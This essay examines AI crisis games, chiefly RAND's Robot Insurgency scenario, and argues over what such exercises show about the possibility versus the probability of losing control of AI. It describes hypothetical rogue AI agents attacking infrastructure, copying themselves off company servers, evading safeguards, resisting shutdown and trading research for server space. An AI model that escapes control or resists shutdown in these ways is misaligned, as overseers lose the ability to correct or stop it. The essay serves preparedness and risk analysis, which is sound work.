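# What AI Crisis Games Show: Possibility Versus Likelihood

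## AI crisis games and the claims drawn from them

An AI crisis game is an exercise in which people play decision-makers in an imagined emergency involving artificial intelligence. They may play cabinet secretaries, company executives or a foreign government, and in some games someone plays the AI system. The emergency is often a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Most people who run these games want to learn what a government or company should have ready before a similar emergency happens. But people also cite the games as evidence about the danger itself, and then it matters whether they mean that the disaster in the game could happen or that it probably will.

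The method comes from the military. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres in the 1820s, and the chief of the Prussian General Staff introduced the game to the army after a demonstration in 1824. The handbook defines a wargame as a game in which the players' decisions affect the course of events and the events affect their decisions. A tabletop exercise is simpler. Billy Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a facilitator presenting a scenario to a roomful of people with a stake in it and talking them through the questions it raises.

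AI crisis games borrow from both. An early one, Intelligence Rising, began in 2018 and was run as unstructured role-play in the first half of 2019. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew on 30 such events, and *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gathers facilitators' lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The game's declared purposes are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and the second is relevant when someone quotes a result from it.

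Other games are one-off events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a game the institute held in Washington in April 2025, in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Some played the CIA or the State Department and others played China. AI companies also hold their own exercises. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others rehearse for a runaway AI that damages critical infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable".

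### How a game arrives at an outcome

Before play, the designers write a scenario, which describes the starting situation and the events to come. Every scenario includes stipulations, which are things the designers assume to be true and that play therefore cannot test. If the designers stipulate that an AI system can copy itself onto servers around the world, players must accept this even if they think no real system could do it. The players then make choices, limited by what they know and what their roles allow.

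Deciding what follows from those choices is called adjudication. The UK Ministry of Defence lists four methods. In free adjudication, the adjudicators rely on their professional judgment. In rigid adjudication, they apply rules and data that the designers fixed in advance. In semi-rigid adjudication, they start from the rules but can overrule them. In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators decide the outcome by collective opinion. The facilitator, who leads the session, often adjudicates too.

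Suppose the players order a data centre to be cut off from the network. A die roll, a table of outcomes or the facilitator's judgment determines whether the order came in time. The facilitator then announces the new situation and the players choose again, and this repeats until the session ends. A run is one playing of the game by one group, from briefing to end. Changing the scenario, the stipulations, the players' choices or the adjudication can change how a run ends.

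*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in War on the Rocks, describes a game in which language models played two nuclear-armed states. In the first version, the states avoided war. In the second, the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war. In the third, the designers also gave that side an explicit objective, to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. Because they ran each version only a few times, the experimenters say they cannot tell whether the objective or the models' own dispositions explain escalation in such games.

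Some exercises leave adjudication out. The designers write the second act in advance, and it stays the same whatever the players do in the first. Rex Brynen of McGill University, whom the Ministry of Defence quotes on this point, would call such an exercise a structured discussion of a scenario rather than a seminar game, because the players' actions have no consequences over time. People use "game", "exercise" and "simulation" for all of these, so readers can't tell from the name whether the players could have changed anything.

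### Robot Insurgency

RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, has probably the largest series of AI crisis games. It states in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but a common one is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human.) One game in the series deals directly with loss of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe it in enough detail to follow from start to finish in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

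The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the US President in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future (in the scenario summary, the first turn comes a little sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026), and players must assume that technology and world politics have not changed much by then, except where the scenario specifies a change.

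In turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on a massive cyberattack on cyber-physical systems, which are machines and equipment controlled by software. The attack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Disruptions have spread across the United States, and similar attacks are reported around the world. The expert does not say who is responsible, but the committee must still recommend a response.

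All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because nearly every other decision depended on the answer. If it was China, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted on its own, players wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it.

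Turn 2 takes place one week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents, under nobody's control, carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. The committee discusses what to do now, and the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first recommendations. In some sessions the players also worked backwards from the crisis to identify what someone could have done to prevent or soften it.

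Smith and colleagues describe no step between turns in which anyone adjudicates the committee's recommendations. The designers had scripted the agents' spread before the first group played, so every group would have received the same news after turn 1, however well it had handled that turn. By Brynen's distinction, this makes Robot Insurgency closer to a structured discussion than to a wargame. It also means that play could not test the agents' abilities. The design fits RAND's aim, which was to record what experienced people ask for when they face this situation.

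RAND ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Its table lists 14 participants in the first run, 13 in the second, 12 in the third and 11 in the fourth. The groups differed more in composition than in size. Current or former government officials filled every place in the fourth run, three of them principals and eight of them staff. The third run had one current or former official, a staff member, and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Over the four runs, officials took 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other institutions took the other 33. The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the runs were not exact repetitions.

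Notetakers recorded each session, and RAND analysts searched the notes for the issues the players' judgments depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them "playbooks") they thought someone should write. The published result is mostly a list of these, with no score or verdict on whether the United States survived.

It also gives no estimate of how likely the crisis is. Smith and colleagues write that it is "unclear how such a risk might manifest", and they justify their choice of subject on the grounds that people often say the risk could be large. Rich Girven introduced the series for RAND after 52 runs of nine scenarios and described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has run more games since, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* alone draws on 26 held between June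 2025 and February 2026.

### Five claims about one path

RAND's stated aim is modest, but a reader can come away from Robot Insurgency with quite different beliefs about the path it presents. In that path, AI agents attack infrastructure, nobody can establish for a week who did it, and the agents spread out of control. The five beliefs below run from weakest to strongest, each with an invented sentence of the kind that might appear in a briefing or news story.

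1. The path is conceivable. Someone can describe it in detail without contradicting themselves. "It is possible to imagine AI agents attacking American infrastructure and spreading worldwide before anyone identifies them."
2. The path is possible in the real world. This adds that actual software, networks and defences would permit it, now or by some stated date. "AI agents could attack American infrastructure and spread worldwide before anyone identifies them."
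3. The path occurred in a given share of runs. "In four out of four runs, AI agents escaped human control and spread around the world."
4. The path is probable given stated conditions. "If companies deploy highly capable AI agents widely and governments have no means of shutting them down, an attack like the one in the game will probably get out of control."
5. The path is probable overall. "An attack like the one in the game will probably hit the United States within 18 months."

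The sentences about what people can imagine and what AI agents could do are possibility claims, meaning claims that something could happen, with no probability attached. The difference between what is imaginable and what agents are able to do is easy to miss because English uses "could" for both. The last two sentences are likelihood claims, meaning claims about how probable something is. A word like "probably" is enough to make a likelihood claim, even without a number.

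The sentence about four out of four runs is harder to place in the ranking because it describes the game, even though its number makes it look like a statistic about AI. It can be true even if no real agent could ever do such a thing. In Robot Insurgency, the designers had also fixed this count before play, since turn 2 opened with the same news every time. Other counts from the same four runs do depend on the players. For example, two of the groups discussed how the public would react, and two did not. I therefore rank the claims by how much a reader who believed each one would tend to conclude about the world, and the ranking does not mean that each claim logically implies the one before it.

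The conditional claim and the overall claim are also further apart than they sound. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that some stated condition holds. If L stands for the path and C for the conditions, the overall probability is

P(L) = P(L given C) × P(C) + P(L given not C) × P(not C).

As a hypothetical example, if the path has a 60 percent chance when the conditions hold and no chance otherwise, and the conditions have a 5 percent chance of holding, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3 percent. Calling the path "probable, if the conditions hold" is therefore consistent with giving it a 3 percent chance overall.

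### Claims about policy options

Games also produce ideas about what to do, and a similar series applies to them. An option may be proposed, feasible, effective, or likely to be chosen. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down cyber-physical systems that the attack might have infected. That they proposed this targeted shutdown is a fact about the runs. Whether the US government could carry it out depends on legal powers, company cooperation and hardware, and the players doubted whether the government could manage it on a wide scale. Whether it would stop the agents depends on the agents as well. The claim that a President would order it is a prediction about how a person would act under pressure.

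These four claims are more independent of one another than the claims about the path. A feasible option may be useless, and an effective one may have such serious drawbacks that no President would order it. Governments also sometimes choose measures that don't work. Even a strong preference among players shows only what they proposed. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in its ten exercises ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need.

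Players' choices can also depend on which danger they fear more. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game the three ran about a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were open to giving up some advantage for an understanding with China.

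### What depends on the difference

RAND writes its reports for people who can act on them. Smith and colleagues write that the players' lists of capabilities and plans "imply areas for investment", now or later. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on RAND's games about economic disruption to recommend emergency fiscal tools that legislators would authorize in advance. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, based on seven two-hour games, recommends investing in new ways to respond to foreign influence campaigns.

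Someone with a fixed budget has to weigh such proposals against others. If she knows only that a rogue-agent attack is conceivable, she might pay for a study or a contingency plan. If she believes one will probably come within 18 months, she might divert money from pandemic preparedness or ordinary cyberdefence. That would be justified if the belief is sound and the money would help.

Lawmakers have a similar problem. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. Real-world possibility may be enough to put a risk on such a list. But when lawmakers decide how heavy a duty to impose, and how much useful activity to give up for it, they also need to consider how probable the harm is and whether the required measures would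 reduce it.

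## How a game can show that a path to loss of control is possible

People who cite an AI crisis game as proof that loss of control could happen seem to need only one run that ends that way. Similarly, a locksmith who opens a lock once proves that it can be picked, however many times he failed before. The comparison is limited because the locksmith opened a real lock, while the players lost control of an AI system that existed only in the game.

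To reach a conclusion about the world, the argument needs one more premise:

1. In one run, certain features of the game (what the AI could do, what the players chose, how the facilitator ruled) led to loss of control.
2. Those features also hold in the world, or could all hold there at the same time, and nothing that the designers left out would have prevented the outcome.
3. Therefore, loss of control could happen in the world.

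The second step is the transfer premise. Most of the evidence for it has to come from outside the game, from what people know about real AI systems, networks and governments. Anyone who agrees about what happened in the run but rejects the conclusion must reject this premise.

A game shows that a path is possible only if its assumptions can all hold at the same time. Robot Insurgency places its rogue agents in a near future whose technology is otherwise much like today's. Agents that capable may be possible one day, but they might not coexist with today's defences, because defenders may have better tools by the time anyone can build such agents.

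Designers' omissions can matter just as much. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a game that failed for this reason, the US Naval War College's Global War Game in 2000. Rubel, who chaired the college's Wargaming Department, had observed the game. Its scenario put the American side on the brink of war, where commanders had to act very fast to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick and aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The organizers concluded that fast, networked command was very good. Rubel thinks the national leadership was played too unrealistically to support any such judgment. To call the victory possible in the real world, someone would have to argue that a real President and cabinet could decide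 that quickly.

Sometimes a lesson from a game applies easily to the real world. In a homeland security game that Rubel mentions, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. The same rule applied outside the game, so the officials could rely on the lesson immediately.

### Conceivable, consistent with the facts, possible now

A path to loss of control can be conceivable, consistent with known facts, or possible with present institutions and technology, and each standard is stricter than the one before. For example, it is conceivable that an AI agent could copy itself out of a laboratory and keep running. This is consistent with known facts if nothing that people have established about software or networks rules it out. To show that it is possible with present institutions and technology, someone has to point to actual means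 by saying which systems the agent can get into, whose computers it would run on, and why the people who could stop it might fail to.

Consistency with known facts is weaker support for a scenario than it sounds, because it depends on how much the person judging knows. The less people know about data centres, the more stories about them will seem consistent with the facts. If a group of officials raises no objection to a scenario, this may only show that none of them knew enough to object. Smith and colleagues deliberately invited a mix of technical AI experts and nontechnical policymakers, because a similar mix might make policy in a real crisis. That mix is sensible for a study of decisions, but it would be an odd choice for a panel checking whether the agents in the scenario could exist.

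### What the story has to explain

A how-possibly explanation is an account of how something could have happened. In 1957, the philosopher of history William Dray distinguished it from an explanation of why something happened. Many philosophers then thought that explaining why an event happened meant showing that it had to happen, given the circumstances. Dray pointed out that someone who asks how an event could have happened wants less than that. Suppose a virus turns up on a computer that has never been online. Its owner is puzzled because the lack of a connection seems to rule out a virus. If she learns that an engineer plugged in an infected USB stick, she understands how it could have happened, even if the stick was far from certain to infect the computer.

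A how-possibly explanation has to identify the apparent obstacle to an outcome and show how it could be overcome. For loss of control, the apparent obstacle is that people own the computers and can switch them off. A story that supports a possibility claim has to explain where the agents run, how they got there, and why the owners can't or won't cut the power. It can use only means that would be available at the time it is set. The published account of Robot Insurgency does not explain how the agents got loose or what keeps them running. The players didn't need this information to manage the crisis, but readers need it to judge whether the crisis is possible.

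AI crisis games also differ from Dray's cases in an important way. The computer's owner knows that her computer has a virus, so if there was no USB stick, the virus must have come some other way. Someone who writes a scenario about loss of control doesn't know that any route to it exists. If the agents' supposed escape route turns out to be closed, there may be no other.

Later philosophers have extended the idea from historical events to scientific models. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, Verreault-Julien (2018) holds that a how-possibly explanation establishes that an explanation is possible, and that models provide evidence for such claims. An AI crisis game is a model that includes people. If his account applies to it, a run can be evidence for a possibility claim without proving it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the transfer premise.

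*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes demonstrating that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, and holds that an explanation achieves more than a description of how the thing might come about. If engineers watched an agent copy itself to an outside server but couldn't work out how it did so, they would have a demonstration but no explanation. A scenario with a detailed but unchecked escape route is only a description. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* draws a similar line between accounts that set aside whether their claims are true, in order to map what is conceptually possible, and partial accounts of a mechanism that really exists. Scenario writers usually produce the first kind, while a security team that finds a real flaw in a water plant's control software has started on the second.

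Philosophers disagree about whether a how-possibly explanation can be complete. According to *How-Possibly Explanation* (Pearson, 2018), David Resnik argued in 1991 that such explanations are inherently incomplete but help set the agenda for further research, while Patrick Forber, in 2010, was among those who revived Dray's view that they can be complete. Whoever is right in general, Resnik's description fits AI crisis games better. When a run ends in loss of control, someone still has to check the transfer premise, and researchers can use the details of the run to decide where to start.

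### When a game's lessons are valid

Rubel regards knowledge as valid if it corresponds to reality well enough to be useful in solving problems. He thinks a war game can never truly predict. At best it is "indicative", by which he means it can point to what might happen in a situation and what might cause what. This is close to a claim about what is possible, and he sets conditions even for that.

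Rubel argues that analysts must trace each event in a game back to the players' decisions and umpires' rulings that produced it. He takes the method from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who used it on real campaigns. Rubel thinks a list of what happened in a game is meaningless by itself because the game was a simulation. Analysts must also look for artifacts, which are defects that corrupt cause and effect within the game. For example, an umpire might read a result from the wrong table, or a faulty display might show an enemy unit far from its true position, and later decisions would then rest on the error.

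Players can introduce artifacts too. Some are bored or don't understand the plan they are testing. Even keen players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in life, because nobody dies and the game has no aftermath. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost their amphibious groups because they had left them in exposed positions. The same tendency could affect an AI crisis game. Players in Robot Insurgency considered responses to the rogue agents that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They may have been more willing to consider such weapons because they wouldn't have to run a country without those electronics afterwards.

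RAND's history gives another reason for caution. In the early 1950s, its mathematics and social science divisions disagreed about what nuclear weapons meant for war, and created the first political-military simulations. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. Someone who had seen only the mathematicians' games could have truthfully said that intelligent people had gone to nuclear war in the game. But to say that a government could do the same, they would have needed grounds for believing that its leaders would reason like the mathematicians in a similar situation.

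Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, agrees with Rubel that games are good at suggesting possibilities. He explains this with the philosopher Charles Peirce's idea of abduction, which means proposing the hypothesis that would best explain puzzling facts. In a game, the players' decisions are the facts, and the analyst proposes a cause. Murphy goes further than Rubel and argues that games can also help test hypotheses, much as case studies do in social science. This may be right for hypotheses about how people decide. But if every game in a series assumes that agents can spread undetected, playing more of them doesn't test that assumption.

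### Schelling's list

The best case for games as a source of possibilities comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in a 1987 essay on war games and exercises. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the central passage. Schelling grants that games motivate people and let them try policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but he thinks an analyst could reach the same insights by ordinary means. He thinks analysis cannot, however, overcome a limit on any single mind. Nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, because anything he puts on the list has already occurred to him.

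An opponent who is trying to win can think of paths to loss of control that the defenders missed. Suppose the security staff of an AI company have listed every way they can think of for a model to escape their network, and all of them are technical. In a game, the person playing the AI offers a rival company free research in return for space on its servers. The staff can now add a route to their list that they might never have found alone.

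Schelling claims that games produce insights that discussion can't. His argument seems weaker here, because a colleague at a meeting can also think of possibilities that haven't occurred to the others. The advantage of a game may be that an opponent has a motive to search for what the other players have missed. They must also respond to her move, whereas people at a meeting can ignore an awkward suggestion.

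Schelling's argument also applies only to moves that the players are free to make. In Robot Insurgency, everything the agents did came from a list the designers wrote before play began, so any surprises had to come from how the committee responded. Even when a player comes up with something new, the argument explains only how the idea came up. Someone still has to find out whether a real AI system could make that offer and whether a real company would accept it.

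### Striking out the stipulations

Rubel gives an example, which he admits is a bit contrived, of how easily an analyst can mistake a designer's decision for a finding. Several ships of a new type sink in each of two games, so the type appears to be vulnerable. The umpires in one game had assessed the ships' defences closely, but those in the other sank ships deliberately to see how commanders would handle reports of the losses. The second game is therefore no evidence that the ships are vulnerable, though it may be good evidence of how commanders handle such reports.

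This suggests testing any claim based on a game by removing everything the designers wrote in, along with everything that follows directly from it, and seeing what is left.

In Robot Insurgency, the designers wrote everything the rogue agents did into the scenario, including the entire loss of control. The four runs therefore do not support the claim that real agents could do the same. Any support for that claim must come from the designers' reasons for writing the scenario that way.

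Some of the topics players discussed can't count as findings either, because the game introduced them. In RAND's summary of turn 1, the US government is already struggling to establish who carried out the attack and considering whether to shut down digital systems. The designers also invited players to discuss attribution, and fictional staffs presented them with courses of action, so it is unsurprising that every group talked about attribution and shutdown.

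The players' reasoning is still useful. Their best responses to different possible attackers conflicted, so they looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues list several, including strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. On shutdown, some argued that the off switch would have to be physically built into a machine, and others that the United States would need help from foreign companies because many of its robots may be imported. When the players tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they didn't have a strong understanding of what needed defending.

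This reasoning does support a possibility claim, though one about people. A US government could prepare for a confrontation with China while a rogue AI was spreading, or lose time because it did not know what to switch off. The transfer premise here is that real officials would reason roughly as these players did. It is easier to defend than the premise about the agents, because the players were really reasoning, and about a third of them were current or former officials. Rubel similarly says that when staff in a game pass reports and orders to each other, the command and control is real even though the battle is imaginary.

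Rubel would still be wary of Robot Insurgency. He thinks an event whose only data are what participants said is not truly a war game, and that its results deserve less weight. The preprint *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* (2024) offers a more generous standard, under which a game's insights are valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect how they understand the situation. Two players can also make the same decision for different reasons, which is why it helps to record discussion, as RAND's notetakers did. The more generous standard seems better for claims about how officials might reason. Rubel's objection still applies to claims about what they would do, since it is much easier to call an attack an act of war in a meeting than to start mobilizing.

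Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with changes, such as giving players the means to attribute the attack quickly or assuming that someone has already invested in protecting infrastructure. That would show which of the players' conclusions depended on the original stipulations.

### When the players cause the loss of control

In a different, hypothetical game, several players run AI companies, and on each turn a company can either test its newest model or deploy it. Under the rules, any model deployed without testing will escape, and every player knows this. On the third turn, a player hears that a rival is about to launch, deploys an untested model to beat them, and loses control of it.

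Here the loss of control depends on a player's choice, and more remains when the stipulations are removed. Without the rule that untested models escape, there is still a player who understood the danger and went ahead because of competition. This is a how-possibly explanation of why anyone would release a system they knew might be uncontrollable, which many people find puzzling. But it covers only the human half of the path. Showing that the whole path is possible would require evidence about real models, such as a test in which one gets past the safeguards that a company actually uses.

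It is easier to show that a path is possible when it needs no new technology. War on the Rocks describes a 1962 game about Vietnam in which the red team, playing the communist side, decided to outlast the United States. The red players explained that they had aimed to win even if it took years, whereas the American side seemed to be aiming not to lose. The lesson drawn at the time was that US troops sent into such a situation would "be there for some time". The Gulf of Tonkin incident, after which the United States greatly expanded its part in the war, came two years later. The red players had chosen their strategy themselves, and it relied mainly on patience, which a real enemy could have too. To check whether the strategy could carry over to a real war, an official could ask what was known about North Vietnam's aims and endurance. An official reading about a rogue AI needs to know what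 the AI could do, but the designers of many games have stipulated this.

### Paths that nobody finds

If the transfer premise holds, one run can show that a path exists, but no practical number of runs can rule one out, because players try only a few of the available moves. The US Naval War College played out a Pacific war many times before the Second World War. Murphy recalls Admiral Chester Nimitz's remark that nothing in the Pacific had come as a surprise except the kamikazes, and considers it only slightly exaggerated. None of those games had produced the idea of pilots deliberately crashing their aircraft into ships.

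Sometimes the people running a game decline to follow a path that someone raises. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet played through their plan. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. According to Rubel, the planners seem to have ignored the question, because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to make another. American carriers did ambush the Japanese carriers in the battle, even though a report on the game could have accurately stated that no run ended in an ambush.

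People can learn something from games even when they don't find the path they are looking for. In an interview archived by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, a participant in Cold War games recalls expecting it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. His first game was meant to study what would happen at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers. After many games, nothing much had happened there. This gave him reason to doubt that escalation was as easy as he had thought, but not to conclude that it was impossible.

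Schelling's limit applies to groups as well. A group of players can't list things that would never occur to any of them, and in an AI crisis game that group includes the person playing the AI. A real system might do things that no human player would think of. If the people playing the AI fail to escape in ten games, the company has learned more about how well its defences work against human ingenuity than about how well they work against the AI.

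### Is a possibility claim too weak to be informative?

A sceptic might accept all this but object that we learn very little from being shown that an AI could escape, because so many other things could also happen. Rubel himself says that almost anything is possible when he discusses a student game in which a very lucky series of dice rolls allowed a small fleet to badly damage a larger one.

Economists face the same worry about simplified models that show only how something might come about. In *How-possibly explanations in economics*, Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien (2021) treat the value of such explanations as an open question and propose only a programme for judging it. For AI crisis games, a reasonable test is whether the claim that a path is possible contradicts anything people rely on. Suppose a company's safety plan assumes that its engineers can always shut a model down. If players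 find a situation in which the engineers can't, and a technical check confirms that it could arise in the company's real systems, then the plan contains a false assumption. This is worth knowing even if nobody can say how often the situation would arise. The engineers also learn which step of the path to block, which they couldn't learn from a vague claim that an AI might somehow escape.

By this test, the sceptic is right about some of the lessons people might draw from Robot Insurgency. Readers who already accept that someone can imagine rogue agents spreading around the world learn nothing new about the agents from Turn 2. Someone who had assumed that the US government could order a shutdown of the affected machines learns more, because players in all four runs doubted that it could do so on a wide scale.

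## Why a single played path says little about its probability

Two officials can agree that the path in a game is possible and still disagree about whether it has one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a list of scenarios, with the probability and damage of each. Without the probabilities, the list describes only a hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in the *Queen Elizabeth*. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes quantitative risk analysis as computing the probability and consequences of each failure. Robot Insurgency came with no probability, so by Kaplan and Garrick's definition it describes a hazard.

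Kaplan and Garrick treat the probability of an event that will happen once or never as a degree of confidence, which they explain with a lottery. Someone who gives an event a 5 percent probability is as confident of it as she would be of drawing a marked coupon from a basket of 1,000 in which 50 are marked.

### The situation in which a game starts

A game begins in one situation, but the world might be in any of several. The overall probability of loss of control is the average of its probability in each situation, weighted by how likely that situation is.

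Suppose an official thinks there are three situations the world might be in five years from now:

| Situation | Probability | Chance of loss of control in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents can't spread without human help | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| They can, and governments have tested ways to stop them | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| They can, and nobody has tested a way to stop them | 5% | 40% | 2% |

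The contributions add up to about 2.6 percent. Suppose she then watches a game that starts in the third situation and goes so badly that she raises her 40 percent to 80. Her total rises to about 4.6 percent. A colleague who agrees with her about everything except how probable the third situation is could have a very different total. If he gives it 1 percent and moves the other 4 points to the first situation, his total after the same game is about 1.4 percent. If he gives it 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, his total is about 40 percent. The game can't show which of them is right about how probable the third situation is.

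Designers also tend to choose bad situations, because governments most need to prepare for those. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control". RAND usually writes its exercises so that the crisis gets worse in the second turn, so that worsening is little evidence of how a real crisis would develop.

One run can't establish the 40 percent either. The Strategy Bridge's *Communicating Uncertainty in #Wargaming Outcomes* calls a run's result one data point among many possible outcomes. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives the example of a lucky missile that sinks one side's only aircraft carrier early in a game. This might happen in 2 to 5 percent of games, but someone who had seen only that game could easily mistake it for the usual result.

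Games can mislead even about wars fought with familiar weapons. Wargaming before the 1991 Gulf War produced estimates of coalition casualties that were more than 20 times too high, according to a draft history by Matt Caffrey quoted in The Strategy Bridge. The estimates influenced many of the Bush administration's decisions.

### What one run does to an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. It is simplest with odds:

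odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Simulating Ability* (2013), a paper about dice in role-playing games, includes a short proof that the weight of evidence can depend only on this ratio. How dramatic the evidence is matters only insofar as the drama would be less probable if the hypothesis were false.

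Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the risk of loss of control is high. She then reads that AI agents escaped human control in Robot Insurgency. The designers wrote the escape into turn 2, so it would have happened in the game whether the real risk was high or low. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and her estimate should stay at 5 percent.

The designers' choice of scenario may be some evidence of the risk, because people who know about AI may be more likely to write about rogue agents if the danger is real. But that evidence is the designers' opinion, which anyone could ask for without running a game. It is also weak here, since Smith and colleagues chose the subject partly because people often discuss it, and people might do so even if the risk were low.

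Now suppose she reads about a different game, in which nobody wrote the ending. If the game is sound, it has a 60 percent chance of ending in loss of control when the real risk is high and a 20 percent chance when it is low. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a run that ends in loss of control triples her odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 13.6 percent.

But the game may not be sound. Rubel writes that there are no accepted criteria for deciding whether a war game is fatally flawed, and that people have little incentive to criticize a game in which others have invested heavily. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this game is flawed, and that a flawed game would have a 60 percent chance of ending in loss of control whatever the real risk is. The chance of that ending is still 60 percent if the real risk is high, but if the risk is low it rises from 20 percent to 40 percent,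 the average for a sound game and a flawed one. The likelihood ratio falls to 60/40, or 1.5, and her odds become 1.5 to 19, or about 7.3 percent.

Counting the coupons in the lottery basket gives the same answer. Of 1,000 coupons, 50 stand for a high risk and 950 for a low one. The run ends in loss of control for 30 of the high-risk coupons (60 percent) and 380 of the low-risk ones (40 percent). So of the 410 coupons that fit what happened, 30, or 7.3 percent, stand for a high risk.

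This is her confidence that the risk is high, and her probability of loss of control changes less. If a high risk means a 30 percent chance of loss of control and a low risk means a 1 percent chance, the run raises her probability of loss of control from about 2.5 percent to about 3.1 percent.

### When one run is better evidence

One run could justify a much larger change in an observer's estimate if it ended in a way that the designers neither wrote nor expected, and that would have been unlikely if the risk were low. For example, an AI company might let its staff use only its real emergency procedures in a game, expecting the procedures to shut the model down easily. Partway through, the staff discover that the shutdown order passes through a system that the model administers. Suppose a discovery this serious has a 45 percent chance if the risk is high and a 5 percent chance if it is low.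 The likelihood ratio is 9, so an observer who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the risk was high should raise that to about 32 percent.

The last of the three conditions matters most. If the designers write the ending, it happens whether the risk is high or low. If they expect it, they may have good reason to think it would happen either way. But surprise alone isn't enough to distinguish high risk from low, because a very unlikely series of dice rolls is equally surprising in both cases.

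The company's discovery is strong evidence because it depends on how the company's systems really work. In many games, the outcome depends more on the adjudicator. A facilitator who believes that AI agents are nearly unstoppable will tend to rule in their favour, whether or not he is right. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a way to isolate the influence of an AI adjudicator. It uses a game about what investigators could prove after AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The experimenters replay 378 of the players' submissions with the same die rolls, so any change in outcome must come from the adjudicator.

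They don't let the game continue from a changed outcome. If they did, the players would face a different world and make different moves, and nobody could trace a later difference to a single ruling. In an ordinary run, play does continue from each outcome, so when the run ends in loss of control, an early ruling or a lucky roll may have contributed as much as anything the designers know about AI.

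The players' opinions can cause a similar problem. The preprint *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where “Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better”?* describes wargames as immersive thought experiments, in which players use what they already know. If an official based her 5 percent estimate on conversations with experts, and those experts then lose control of the AI in a game, she may be counting their opinions twice when she raises it.

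### Adding steps to a story

A scenario has to be specific for people to play it, but each specific detail makes the story less probable. Suppose a story about a rogue agent has six steps:

1. A company deploys an agent that could keep itself running without help.
2. The agent tries to copy itself to computers outside the company.
3. It gets past the company's safeguards.
4. It finds servers to run on.
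5. Nobody notices for a week.
6. Every attempt to shut it down fails.

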